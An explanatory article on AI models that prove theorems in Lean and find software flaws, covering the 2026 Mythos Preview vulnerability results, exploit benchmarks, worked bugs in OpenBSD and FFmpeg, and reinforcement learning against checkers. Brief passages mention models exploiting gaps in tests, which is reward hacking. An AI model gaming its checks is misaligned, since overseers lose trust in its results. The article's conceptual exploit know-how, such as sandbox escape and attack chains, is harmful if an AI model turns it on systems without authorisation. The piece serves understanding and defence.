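# Language models that prove theorems and find software flaws: shared ability, dual use and release decisions

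## What are theorem proving and vulnerability finding, and why are they discussed together?

Theorem proving means showing that a mathematical statement is true through reasoning that leaves no gaps. Vulnerability finding means searching for flaws in software, or in the methods it relies on, that let someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading a stranger's mail or taking over a server. For most of their history, mathematicians did the first and security researchers did the second, and their work overlapped mainly in cryptography.

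In 2026 general-purpose AI systems were suddenly good at both. In April Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that its new Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) reported. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that a new system had needed less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Metz, in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*

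If proving theorems and finding ways to break into software depend on the same skill, a laboratory that makes a model better at the first will also make it better at the second, whether it wants to or not. If the skills are separate, the laboratory could in principle improve the model's mathematics without making it better at break-ins.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text, computes how probable each possible next fragment is, picks one, and repeats. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers, which training adjusts first so that the model predicts a vast body of existing text and later so that it gives useful answers. On its own, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program, called a scaffold, carries out commands in that text, such as opening a file or running code, and feeds the results back to the model.

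*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold for finding software flaws. The researchers put a piece of software and its source code on an isolated machine and essentially ask the model, in a paragraph of instructions, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it. The researchers point each agent at a different file to avoid hundreds of reports of the same flaw, and a final agent filters out trivial reports.

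### What a proof is, and what Lean checks

An informal proof, the kind in journals and textbooks, mixes ordinary language with symbols and skips steps the reader can fill in. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is enough to write them as 2a and 2b and note that their sum is 2(a + b). Expert readers have to judge whether a longer proof holds, and they get tired and make mistakes.

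A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. The program is called a proof assistant, and the one researchers most often pair with language models is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft more than a decade ago. In Lean, the statement about even numbers looks roughly like `∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)`, which means that for all natural numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. The proof follows, and a small core program, the kernel, checks it. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) stress that the kernel is the part one has to trust, while the proof itself can come from anywhere. This suits language models well, because a model that often produces wrong proofs can do no harm if the kernel rejects them.

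The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. According to the official Lean manual, the check is meaningful only to a reader who believes that the formal statement matches the informal one and who trusts the imported libraries. A lecture in a mini-course at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, also warns that a proof can pass the check but prove the wrong theorem. Such mistakes are easy to make. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there is no negative number to return, so a theorem that involves subtraction can be true for a reason unrelated to the original question.

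Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so it can be used to prove statements about programs. Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked steps, that a program meets a written specification. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a slide talk by the language's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. De Moura had not expected that to be possible yet.

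### Flaws, exploits and the tools for finding them

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters because few programmers write down obvious rules, such as that strangers must not read users' mail. NIST's *vulnerability*, from the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit.

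Carlini and colleagues explain a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD in which a server copied up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with room for 96. The server checked the length of the data against the limit of 400 instead of the space available, and that faulty check is the vulnerability. An input that demonstrates the vulnerability, such as an overlong message that crashes the machine, is called a proof of concept, which is unrelated to mathematical proof. An exploit is a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something. Here, the surplus bytes would have to overwrite exactly the right parts of memory to give the sender control. Gaining control is often harder than causing a crash, and a serious attack may chain several vulnerabilities together. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, were more worried by Mythos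 Preview's skill at building whole attack chains than at finding flaws.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about when it is found. NIST uses the term *zero day attack* for an attack that exploits such a flaw. An N-day is a flaw that is already public. A repair is usually available, but every machine without it remains vulnerable. Zero-days are especially useful for testing language models. A model may identify an old flaw by recalling a description from its training data, but no such description exists for a flaw that nobody had found.

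The FreeBSD flaw is a memory error, meaning that the program accesses memory it shouldn't. Searching for such errors is easier to automate because a tool can detect them as they happen. AddressSanitizer, the best-known such tool, monitors a running program and stops it at the first illegal access. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 reports of this kind, produced by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and every one proved to be real.

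Memory errors are also a typical target of fuzzing, the main automated method for finding flaws before language models. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of random or mutated inputs and checks for crashes, which requires no understanding of the code. In November 2024, for example, the fuzzer Syzkaller found an out-of-bounds memory access in the Linux kernel's firewall code.

Logic errors are harder to find because the program never crashes or touches the wrong memory. Instead, it does something it should not, such as letting a visitor log in without a password. To notice the error, you have to know the rule the code was supposed to obey, which programmers call an invariant. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a model to find such errors, testing them on 21 old bugs whose fixes were public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's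 AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that when the model saw only the source code, model-assisted fuzzing found none of the 21. Informal correctness proofs, in which the model argues that the code follows its rules, found eight, and ordinary code review found 11. When the researchers also supplied the broken rule, the proofs found all 21 and the review found 20.

Reasoning very like mathematics finds flaws, but here it did no better than careful reading until someone stated the rule. The results warrant some caution because several recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code.

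Much of the published testing uses capture-the-flag contests instead of real software. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and contestants score by retrieving it. VentureBeat reports that Claude ranked in the top 3% of one such contest, PicoCTF, and solved 19 of 20 challenges in another. These tests are simple to score and repeat, but they are easier than real work because contestants know there is a flaw to find.

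### Training against a checker

Theorem proving and vulnerability finding both have checkers, which are automatic tests of whether an attempt succeeded. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof, a flag is right or wrong, and AddressSanitizer either reports an error on an input or doesn't. A laboratory can train a model against a checker using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this method to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), it spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its R1 model.

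Suppose a model makes eight attempts to prove a statement in Lean, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The kernel rejects six, which earn a reward of 0, and accepts two, which earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.25. In the variant that DeepSeek used, the training program subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation (a measure of their spread, here about 0.43). Each successful attempt then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word choices in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable, in proportion to the scores. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The program repeats this process on new problems many thousands of times, and nobody has to show the model a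 correct proof. The rest of the procedure is the same if unit tests (small automatic checks of what a piece of code does) replace the kernel.

Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check many answers quickly. An older approach relies on people's judgements of which answer is better, and those are slow to collect and often inconsistent. The method is weaker on hard problems, where successes may be rare, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. In the example above, if all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

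Checkers also differ in what a pass guarantees. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement holds, whereas passing tests shows only that none of the tested failures occurred in the code. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from this asymmetry. Training can then reward wrong answers that pass; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that exploits gaps in the tests. Much mathematical training has a similar problem, because the checker compares only the final answer and will reward a correct number reached by a bad argument. Some work that looks like mathematics has no automatic checker. In *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, Zhou (2026) had to build the reward for auditing written security proofs from experts' judgements.

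### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that mathematics and hacking are "the same skill" in these systems may mean quite different things.

People who discuss the two together may mean only that one model can do both, which wouldn't show that the abilities are related. One good example is enough to establish this claim. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model it uses to find software flaws, to discover an attack on the mathematics of a proposed signature scheme called HAWK, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

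Or they may mean that the abilities are correlated, so that models with higher scores in mathematics tend to have higher scores in security too. This could happen without one ability improving the other, because newer models are generally built with more computing power and data, and nearly every score goes up. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) charts results in coding, mathematics and science over time, and results like these could rise together for the same reason.

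When people discuss theorem proving and vulnerability finding together, the strongest claim they may be making is that training a model in one improves it at the other, much as cycling makes stairs easier to climb. Researchers call this capability transfer. One could test for it by taking two copies of the same model, training one further on mathematics alone, and comparing how well each finds software flaws.

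Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, and that these emerged from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They don't list mathematics, though they may well count mathematical training as part of reasoning. This is also a laboratory's account of its own model, not a controlled experiment. Whether mathematical training makes a model better at break-ins matters in practice, because if it does, a laboratory cannot keep its model harmless just by leaving security exercises out of the training.

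### Dual use

Dual use means being useful for both protection and attack. Vulnerability finding is an unusually clear case, because the report a maintainer uses to repair a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. Attackers can also learn from the repair itself by comparing the old code with the new to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. They find some reassurance in the history of fuzzers, which raised the same fear when they were new and did help attackers, but are now a standard tool of defence. Most theorems do not have this dual use. The exceptions are in cryptography, where a proof about hard problems can also provide a way to break a code.

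### The year 2026 in outline

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026) reported that OpenAI followed the next week with GPT-5.4-Cyber, also for vetted partners. The HAWK attack came in July and the Navier–Stokes announcement in September. On 22 October Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented formal proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind new encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. One contains a theoretical attack that Anthropic says poses no practical threat to today's systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical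 Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

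## What do proving a theorem and finding a flaw have in common?

Trying to prove a false claim can lead to a counterexample. One example is the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. This is true for the first forty cases, up to n = 39, but a proof has to cover the rest. Someone attempting one might rewrite the expression as n(n + 1) + 41, which shows that 41 divides the total whenever it divides n or n + 1. After n = 0, this first happens at n = 40, where the total is 1,681, or 41 × 41, so the claim is false.

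A search for a software flaw can go the same way. Let P(x) mean that a program behaves safely on input x. The claim that the program is safe is ∀x P(x), "for every x, P(x)". Its negation is ∃x ¬P(x), "there is an x for which P(x) fails", and finding a security flaw often means finding such an x. In the FreeBSD flaw described earlier, the property was that the server never copies more data than the space can hold, and an overlong message is the counterexample. A counterexample matters for security only if an outsider can supply the input and gains something by it.

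This is a likeness between two tasks, and it leaves open whether training a model on one makes it better at the other.

### Tools that search for the counterexample

Programmers built tools on this link long before language models. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) traces one of them, symbolic execution, to the mid-1970s. Its first example is a short function that takes two whole numbers, a and b. The function sets x to 1 and y to 0. If a is not zero, it changes y to 4, and if b is also zero, it changes x to 2(a + b). The programmer claims that x and y always differ at the end.

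Each input can take about four billion values, so random tests will probably never hit a bad pair. Symbolic execution leaves a and b as unknowns and follows every route through the code. If a is zero, x is 1 and y is 0, so the claim holds. If neither is zero, x is 1 and y is 4, so it holds again. On the remaining route, where only b is zero, x is 2(a + b) and y is 4, so the claim fails when a = 2 and b = 0.

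An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the last step by looking for values that make a formula true. *Model Checking in BSD Userland and Kernel* (Handville, 2026) presents SMT as an extension of SAT, the older problem of finding such values for formulas built only from true and false. The first general method for SAT dates from 1962. SMT adds integers, strings, lists and other types of data. A processor does arithmetic with circuits of true and false signals, so a solver can turn a question about 32-bit addition into a very large SAT problem.

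According to *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), early symbolic execution had no solver efficient enough for real programs, and newer solvers such as STP and Z3 made it practical. Z3 came from Microsoft Research, and one of its two original developers, Leonardo de Moura, later started Lean.

Model checking tests whether a finite model of a system meets a specification. Real programs contain loops that may run forever, so *bounded* model checking unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, which turns the program into one long formula. The tool then adds the negation of the property being checked and gives the combined formula to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the property holds up to the chosen bound. Symbolic execution has the same two possible outcomes. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) points out that if every path works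 correctly, the program is proved correct.

These tools found flaws that other methods missed. Baldoni and colleagues report that symbolic execution accounted for nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a contest for machines that would find, exploit and patch flaws on their own, which brought the technique to a wider audience.

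Kryptos Logic (2015), a security firm, examined a small piece of code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The code was supposed to add 2ab to a running total stored in three words of memory, but it sometimes lost a carry. The firm gave Z3 the rule that the new total should equal the old total plus 2ab. Z3 returned five numbers on which the faulty code broke this rule, and it printed "proved" for the corrected code.

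Then a reader noticed that the proof was wrong. The solver's arithmetic wrapped round at 2⁹⁶, the capacity of three 32-bit words, so it could not detect a total that overflowed them. With a few extra bits in the solver's arithmetic, the corrected code failed the check too. The same code passed again only after the firm added to the theorem the assumption that the running total starts below 2⁹⁵, which was reasonable given how OpenSSL used the code.

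### The OpenBSD flaw as a failed lemma

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw is easiest to understand as a false lemma (a lemma is a small theorem that a larger argument relies on).

A computer sending data over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which have arrived. Since 1998 OpenBSD has supported reports that a particular range has arrived, such as bytes 15 to 20, even if earlier bytes are missing. The sender keeps a list of holes, the stretches of data the receiver has not yet acknowledged. The code deletes a hole when a report fills it. If a report starts above the highest byte acknowledged so far, there must be a new gap, so the code attaches a new hole to the last one on the list.

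The second step needs a last hole to attach to. A comment in the source code asserted that there was one: "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)". NULL is the value of a pointer that leads nowhere. Suppose the list has only one hole, which starts at h. Let r be the highest acknowledged byte and s the start of the new report. The comment then depends on this lemma:

*A report cannot both delete the only hole and start above r.*

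The proof has two steps. To delete the hole, the report must start at or before it, so s ≤ h. The hole lies below the highest acknowledged byte, so h ≤ r. Therefore s ≤ r, and the report does not start above r.

That is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits and return to zero after about 4.3 billion. Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD therefore compared two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result.

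The same thing happens with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255. A signed 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127, so a difference of 128 or more becomes that difference minus 256. The code treats a as below b when the signed value of a − b is negative. This makes sense for a counter that wraps. For example, 250 − 5 is 245, which becomes −11, so 250 counts as eleven places before 5. The method works as long as the two numbers are less than half the range apart.

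Now let the hole start at 10 and the highest acknowledged byte be 20.

| Start of report | Minus 10 | Minus 20 | Below 10? | Above 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | −12 | yes | no |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | no | yes |
| 140 | 130, which wraps to −126 | 120 | yes | yes |

The value 140 counts as both above 20 and below 10. Since 10 is also below 20, the ordering is circular. The error in the proof is the step from s ≤ h and h ≤ r to s ≤ r, which is invalid when the ordering is circular.

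Only about ten of the 256 possible values, those between roughly 138 and 148, satisfy both comparisons. With 32-bit numbers and the same distance between hole and highest byte, still only about ten of more than four billion values do, so random testing has little chance of finding one.

Genuine byte numbers are always close together, but the report comes from another machine, which can send any number. The code checked that the end of the reported range was plausible, but not the start. Given a start like 140, the code could delete the only hole and then try to attach a new one to nothing, crashing the machine.

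In March, OpenBSD (2026) published a repair that adds the missing check. The code now ignores any report that starts below the first unacknowledged byte. In the example, that byte is 10 and 140 − 10 wraps to −126, so the code discards the report.

The check also restores the lemma in general. Call the first unacknowledged byte u, and let i, j and k be the distances of s, h and r ahead of u. The new check ensures that i is between 0 and 127. The distances j and k are also in that range, because h and r refer to data the sender actually sent. The difference between two numbers from 0 to 127 lies between −127 and 127, so it never wraps. The code's comparisons therefore agree with ordinary ones, so i ≤ j and j ≤ k imply i ≤ k, and the two-line proof works. The repair also makes the code confirm that a last hole exists before using it, so the machine no longer depends on the lemma alone.

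Finding the OpenBSD flaw does seem to require a mathematical step that finding others doesn't, though Carlini and colleagues don't say that Mythos Preview wrote out a lemma. Fort, who works at AISLE, a company with its own flaw-finding system, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that such systems matter more than the model inside them. Fort gave eight smaller models the relevant functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD. All eight spotted the plain overflow in FreeBSD, but only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole OpenBSD argument, and Qwen3 32B called the OpenBSD code robust. But, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out, the models had been told where to look and what kinds of bug to consider, which removes much of the work.

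Fort later tested the opposite skill, recognising that code is safe. Six of the models, all of which had reliably found the real flaw in the old FreeBSD function, judged the repaired version three times each. GPT-OSS-120b was correct every time, but three others reported a flaw in all three runs. Finding flaws is therefore not enough to show that a model can prove code safe, because a model that called all code flawed would find every flaw too.

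### Asking a language model for a proof

If a failed proof exposes a flaw, asking a language model for a proof might help it find flaws that it misses in ordinary review. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes trials of this kind on the company's blockchain, Monad. The company's engineers wanted to prove that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. They used Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean.

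One early design let users change the balance they kept in reserve for fees, and briefly after a change, the network could accept a transaction whose fee could not be paid. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the flaw when it reviewed the design document but found it when it attempted a Rocq proof. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only bugs that didn't exist in ordinary review, but found the real one after reading an old proof about a different design. GPT-5.4 found the flaw without a proof, as did Claude Opus 4.8 in June.

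A second mistake was in the program itself, and Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated reviews. The engineers then gave the model a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, and it produced a bogus one. When they asked it to look for a counterexample to the same specification, it found the bug. Category Labs says models often spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find the counterexample at once when asked for one.

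So although a proof and a counterexample answer the same question, it matters a lot which one the model is looking for. But the company ran only a few trials, on its own code. Asking for a counterexample also hints that one exists, and a reviewer facing unfamiliar code gets no such hint.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Engineers at Category Labs wrote the theorem to be proved, but most code has no written specification. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system in which language models propose the missing properties and a bounded model checker tests them.

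In their opening example, a function reads four bytes from a location in memory. The model first generates the claim that the function is safe whenever the location is not NULL. The checker returns a counterexample, a valid location with fewer than four readable bytes. But no other part of the program calls the function that way. The model therefore strengthens the assumption to require four readable bytes, and the proof succeeds. The counterexample exposed a badly stated theorem, and the program had no active flaw.

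Adding an assumption is risky because anyone can eliminate a counterexample by assuming it can't occur. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a new assumption only if a solver confirms that the known callers respect it. Other programs that call the function might still violate the assumption, and whether that would be a security flaw depends on what the function's developers promised.

Much of the work is sorting real flaws from such false alarms. On VibeOS, a small operating system written with substantial help from language models, the checker produced 3,670 raw counterexamples in 600 functions. After merging duplicates and testing whether the rest of the program could produce the bad inputs, BMC-Agent had 161 candidates left. It finally reported 43, and Sun and colleagues confirmed 21 of them by reading the code. They also sent 42 fixes to the developers of Linux, who had merged 14 by 23 November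 2026. Nearly all 14 correct how device drivers switch clocks and power on or off, and such bugs are seldom useful to an attacker.

Logic errors are harder still. Carlini and colleagues say they cannot confirm these as reliably as memory errors, where confirmation is near-perfect. In their example, Linux places its core code at a random location in memory so that attackers cannot predict where it is. Mythos Preview found that Linux, by design, gave ordinary programs one of the addresses this was meant to hide. The code worked as written, and it was a flaw only because it defeated the purpose of hiding the addresses.

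Turning a flaw into an exploit also takes knowledge of the particular system. A theorem is true on every computer, but Carlini and colleagues warn that recompiling Linux with different settings would probably break the details of the exploits they describe. In the FreeBSD case, they might have expected a standard compiler safeguard to block the attack. It didn't cover the type of data involved, which they noticed only because the model tried the attack. Mythos Preview also found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans, other defences had kept it from exploiting any of them over a network. Mathematical reasoning can help a model combine such facts but can't supply them.

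The most important difference is that a proof of safety must cover every case, while an attacker needs only one that fails. An attacker is like a mathematician trying to refute a conjecture, and a defender is like one trying to prove it. A program with 30 two-way branches in a row has more than a billion possible routes, and loops can add many more. Baldoni and colleagues say that exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to work beyond small applications, but that a partial search is often enough to find an input that crashes the program.

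Sun and colleagues tested a model checker on 29 Linux driver programs, each with a known error. It reached the error in 10 when it worked alone and in 18 when language models steered it. It reached no verdict on the remaining 11, which is not evidence that the code is safe. Carlini and colleagues ran their OpenBSD search a thousand times for under $20,000, and the run that found the flaw cost less than $50. An attacker could have stopped after that run, but even a thousand runs don't rule out other flaws.

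A proof that a program is correct can leave the code around the program unchecked. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run.

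## What have the strongest models proved, and what flaws have they found?

The companies that build these models did most of the measuring. Outsiders can verify some of the results, for instance by running a Lean proof through a checker, but they can't confirm a count of unrepaired flaws because the companies withhold the details to avoid helping attackers.

### Flaws found by Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic say that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within weeks. When they wrote in April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, so the researchers could describe only a few, such as the OpenBSD flaw.

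Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. In the H.264 video format, a frame consists of slices, and each slice consists of small blocks of pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it has to check whether a neighbouring block belongs to the same slice, so it keeps a table with the slice number of every position in the frame. Each entry has 16 bits and can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet".

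The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. This does no harm in ordinary videos, which use a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. The numbering starts at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535. When FFmpeg decodes a block at the edge of that slice, it can look up a neighbour that doesn't exist, find 65,535 in the table and treat the neighbour as part of the same slice. It then writes outside its own memory and crashes.

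The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it ever since. Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit.

For some unrepaired flaws, the researchers published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document they hold. Outsiders have to trust the researchers about these flaws until the documents are released. Anyone can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the text has not changed since April.

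Anthropic also paid security contractors to review the model's reports by hand. In 89% of 198 reports, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model, and in 98% they were within one level. If the remaining reports are as accurate, the model has found over a thousand more critical flaws. That estimate is quite uncertain because Anthropic sends its reviewers the most severe candidates first, so the 198 may not be typical.

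### Turning a flaw into an exploit

The most quoted comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier model used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 other attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards an exploit.

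flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a sceptical blog post, objects that this was not really Firefox. The engine ran without the sandbox that normally confines a web page's code, Opus 4.6 had supplied the crashes, and Mozilla had already shipped the repairs. These are fair points. The figure of 181 says nothing about whether Mythos Preview can find flaws or take over a complete, up-to-date browser. But Opus 4.6 had the same flaws to work with and almost always failed, so the test does show a large gain in writing exploits.

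In another of Anthropic's tests, the models have to find the flaw as well. The company regularly runs them on about a thousand programs from OSS-Fuzz, a project that fuzzes open-source software. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers grade the worst crash it causes from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the first two tiers and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs. The test is private, so nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce these results.

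Two academic benchmarks appeared soon afterwards. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and it has 300 turns to build an exploit. The benchmark then tests for 16 capabilities in five tiers. At the bottom, the model only has to reach or trigger the flaw. Further up, it has to manipulate memory inside V8's sandbox and then escape from it. At the top, it has to run arbitrary code in the V8 process.

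A program, rather than a human or language model, scores each exploit. For the lower tiers, it runs the exploit on the vulnerable and repaired copies and compares the results. For the higher tiers, V8 issues a challenge that the exploit has to answer. The program repeats this with the memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on an address the model happened to see once will fail.

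Cheng and colleagues report that every model could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. It reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that tier in the standard set-up, though one reached it on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold. One of the exploits particularly impressed Lee, who had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit. They had dismissed it as too complex.

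ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions, tests models on 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and OSS-Fuzz programs. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to break into a running copy of the software and retrieve a secret string. A second model judges whether the first used the intended flaw or found another way in.

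| ExploitGym result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| Retrieved the string by any route | 36 | 226 |

The 157 successes are about 17% of the 898 flaws, but many of the flaws could never give an attacker control. The benchmark's creators estimated that 60–70% could, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited 25–29% of the exploitable flaws. The standard run also switches off some defences an attacker would face in practice, which makes the test easier.

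Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results and transcripts it gave them. Both benchmarks use published flaws, which a model might reproduce from its training data. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by testing models on 12 attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All 12 attacks became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract, and it took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next best model.

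### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview got stuck in a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. Epoch AI reports that when AISI later tested the version Anthropic had given its partners, it finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts,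 while every other model failed each time.

These results are strong evidence that Anthropic didn't simply choose tests that favored its model. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

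### Better at finding flaws, or just searching harder?

The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from AISLE's test, in which all eight small models recognised the FreeBSD overflow when shown the relevant function. Fort argues that finding flaws involves choosing which code to examine, spotting the error, ruling out false alarms and writing the fix. If cheap models can do much of this, a company can use them to scan all the code instead of relying on one expensive model to pick the right part.

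AISLE also gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. The program makes a list of three items: the word "safe", some text typed by a visitor, and the word "moresafe". It then deletes the first item, which leaves the visitor's text first and "moresafe" second, and puts the second item into a database query. The visitor's text therefore never reaches the database. GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, worked this out, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the GPT-5.4 models did not. GPT-OSS-120b, which had recovered the whole OpenBSD argument, also failed. Fort concludes that no model is best at every security task, though this test used a single snippet from a well-known set that large models have almost certainly seen in training.

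The small models did less well at inventing an attack. The instructions for Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit took up more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview solved this by triggering the flaw repeatedly and delivering the instructions in 15 requests. When Fort described the problem to the small models, none found that solution, but several suggested others. DeepSeek R1, for example, proposed a much shorter set of instructions that would first give the attacker full control of the machine and leave the rest for later. This might work, but AISLE didn't try it.

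Fort admits that the experiments don't show that small models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares the experiments to describing a lockpick without making one, and says that people who cited them often claimed far more than AISLE had. Fort replied in the discussion of the same post that the critics had confused the "toy experiments" with AISLE's actual work. AISLE has found flaws in heavily checked software, including 15 in OpenSSL and five in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

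That record is good evidence for the company's system as a whole. However, the system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show what the small ones can do alone. AISLE also has a commercial interest in concluding that the system matters more than the model. But The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that a second study also found that small open models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased.

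Much of the disagreement about how Mythos Preview compares with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 goes away once finding flaws and exploiting them are treated as separate skills, as Epoch AI does. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3–13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1–5 months). These intervals are wide, so the index alone isn't enough to tell how far apart the models are. Some people had called the two equal based on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

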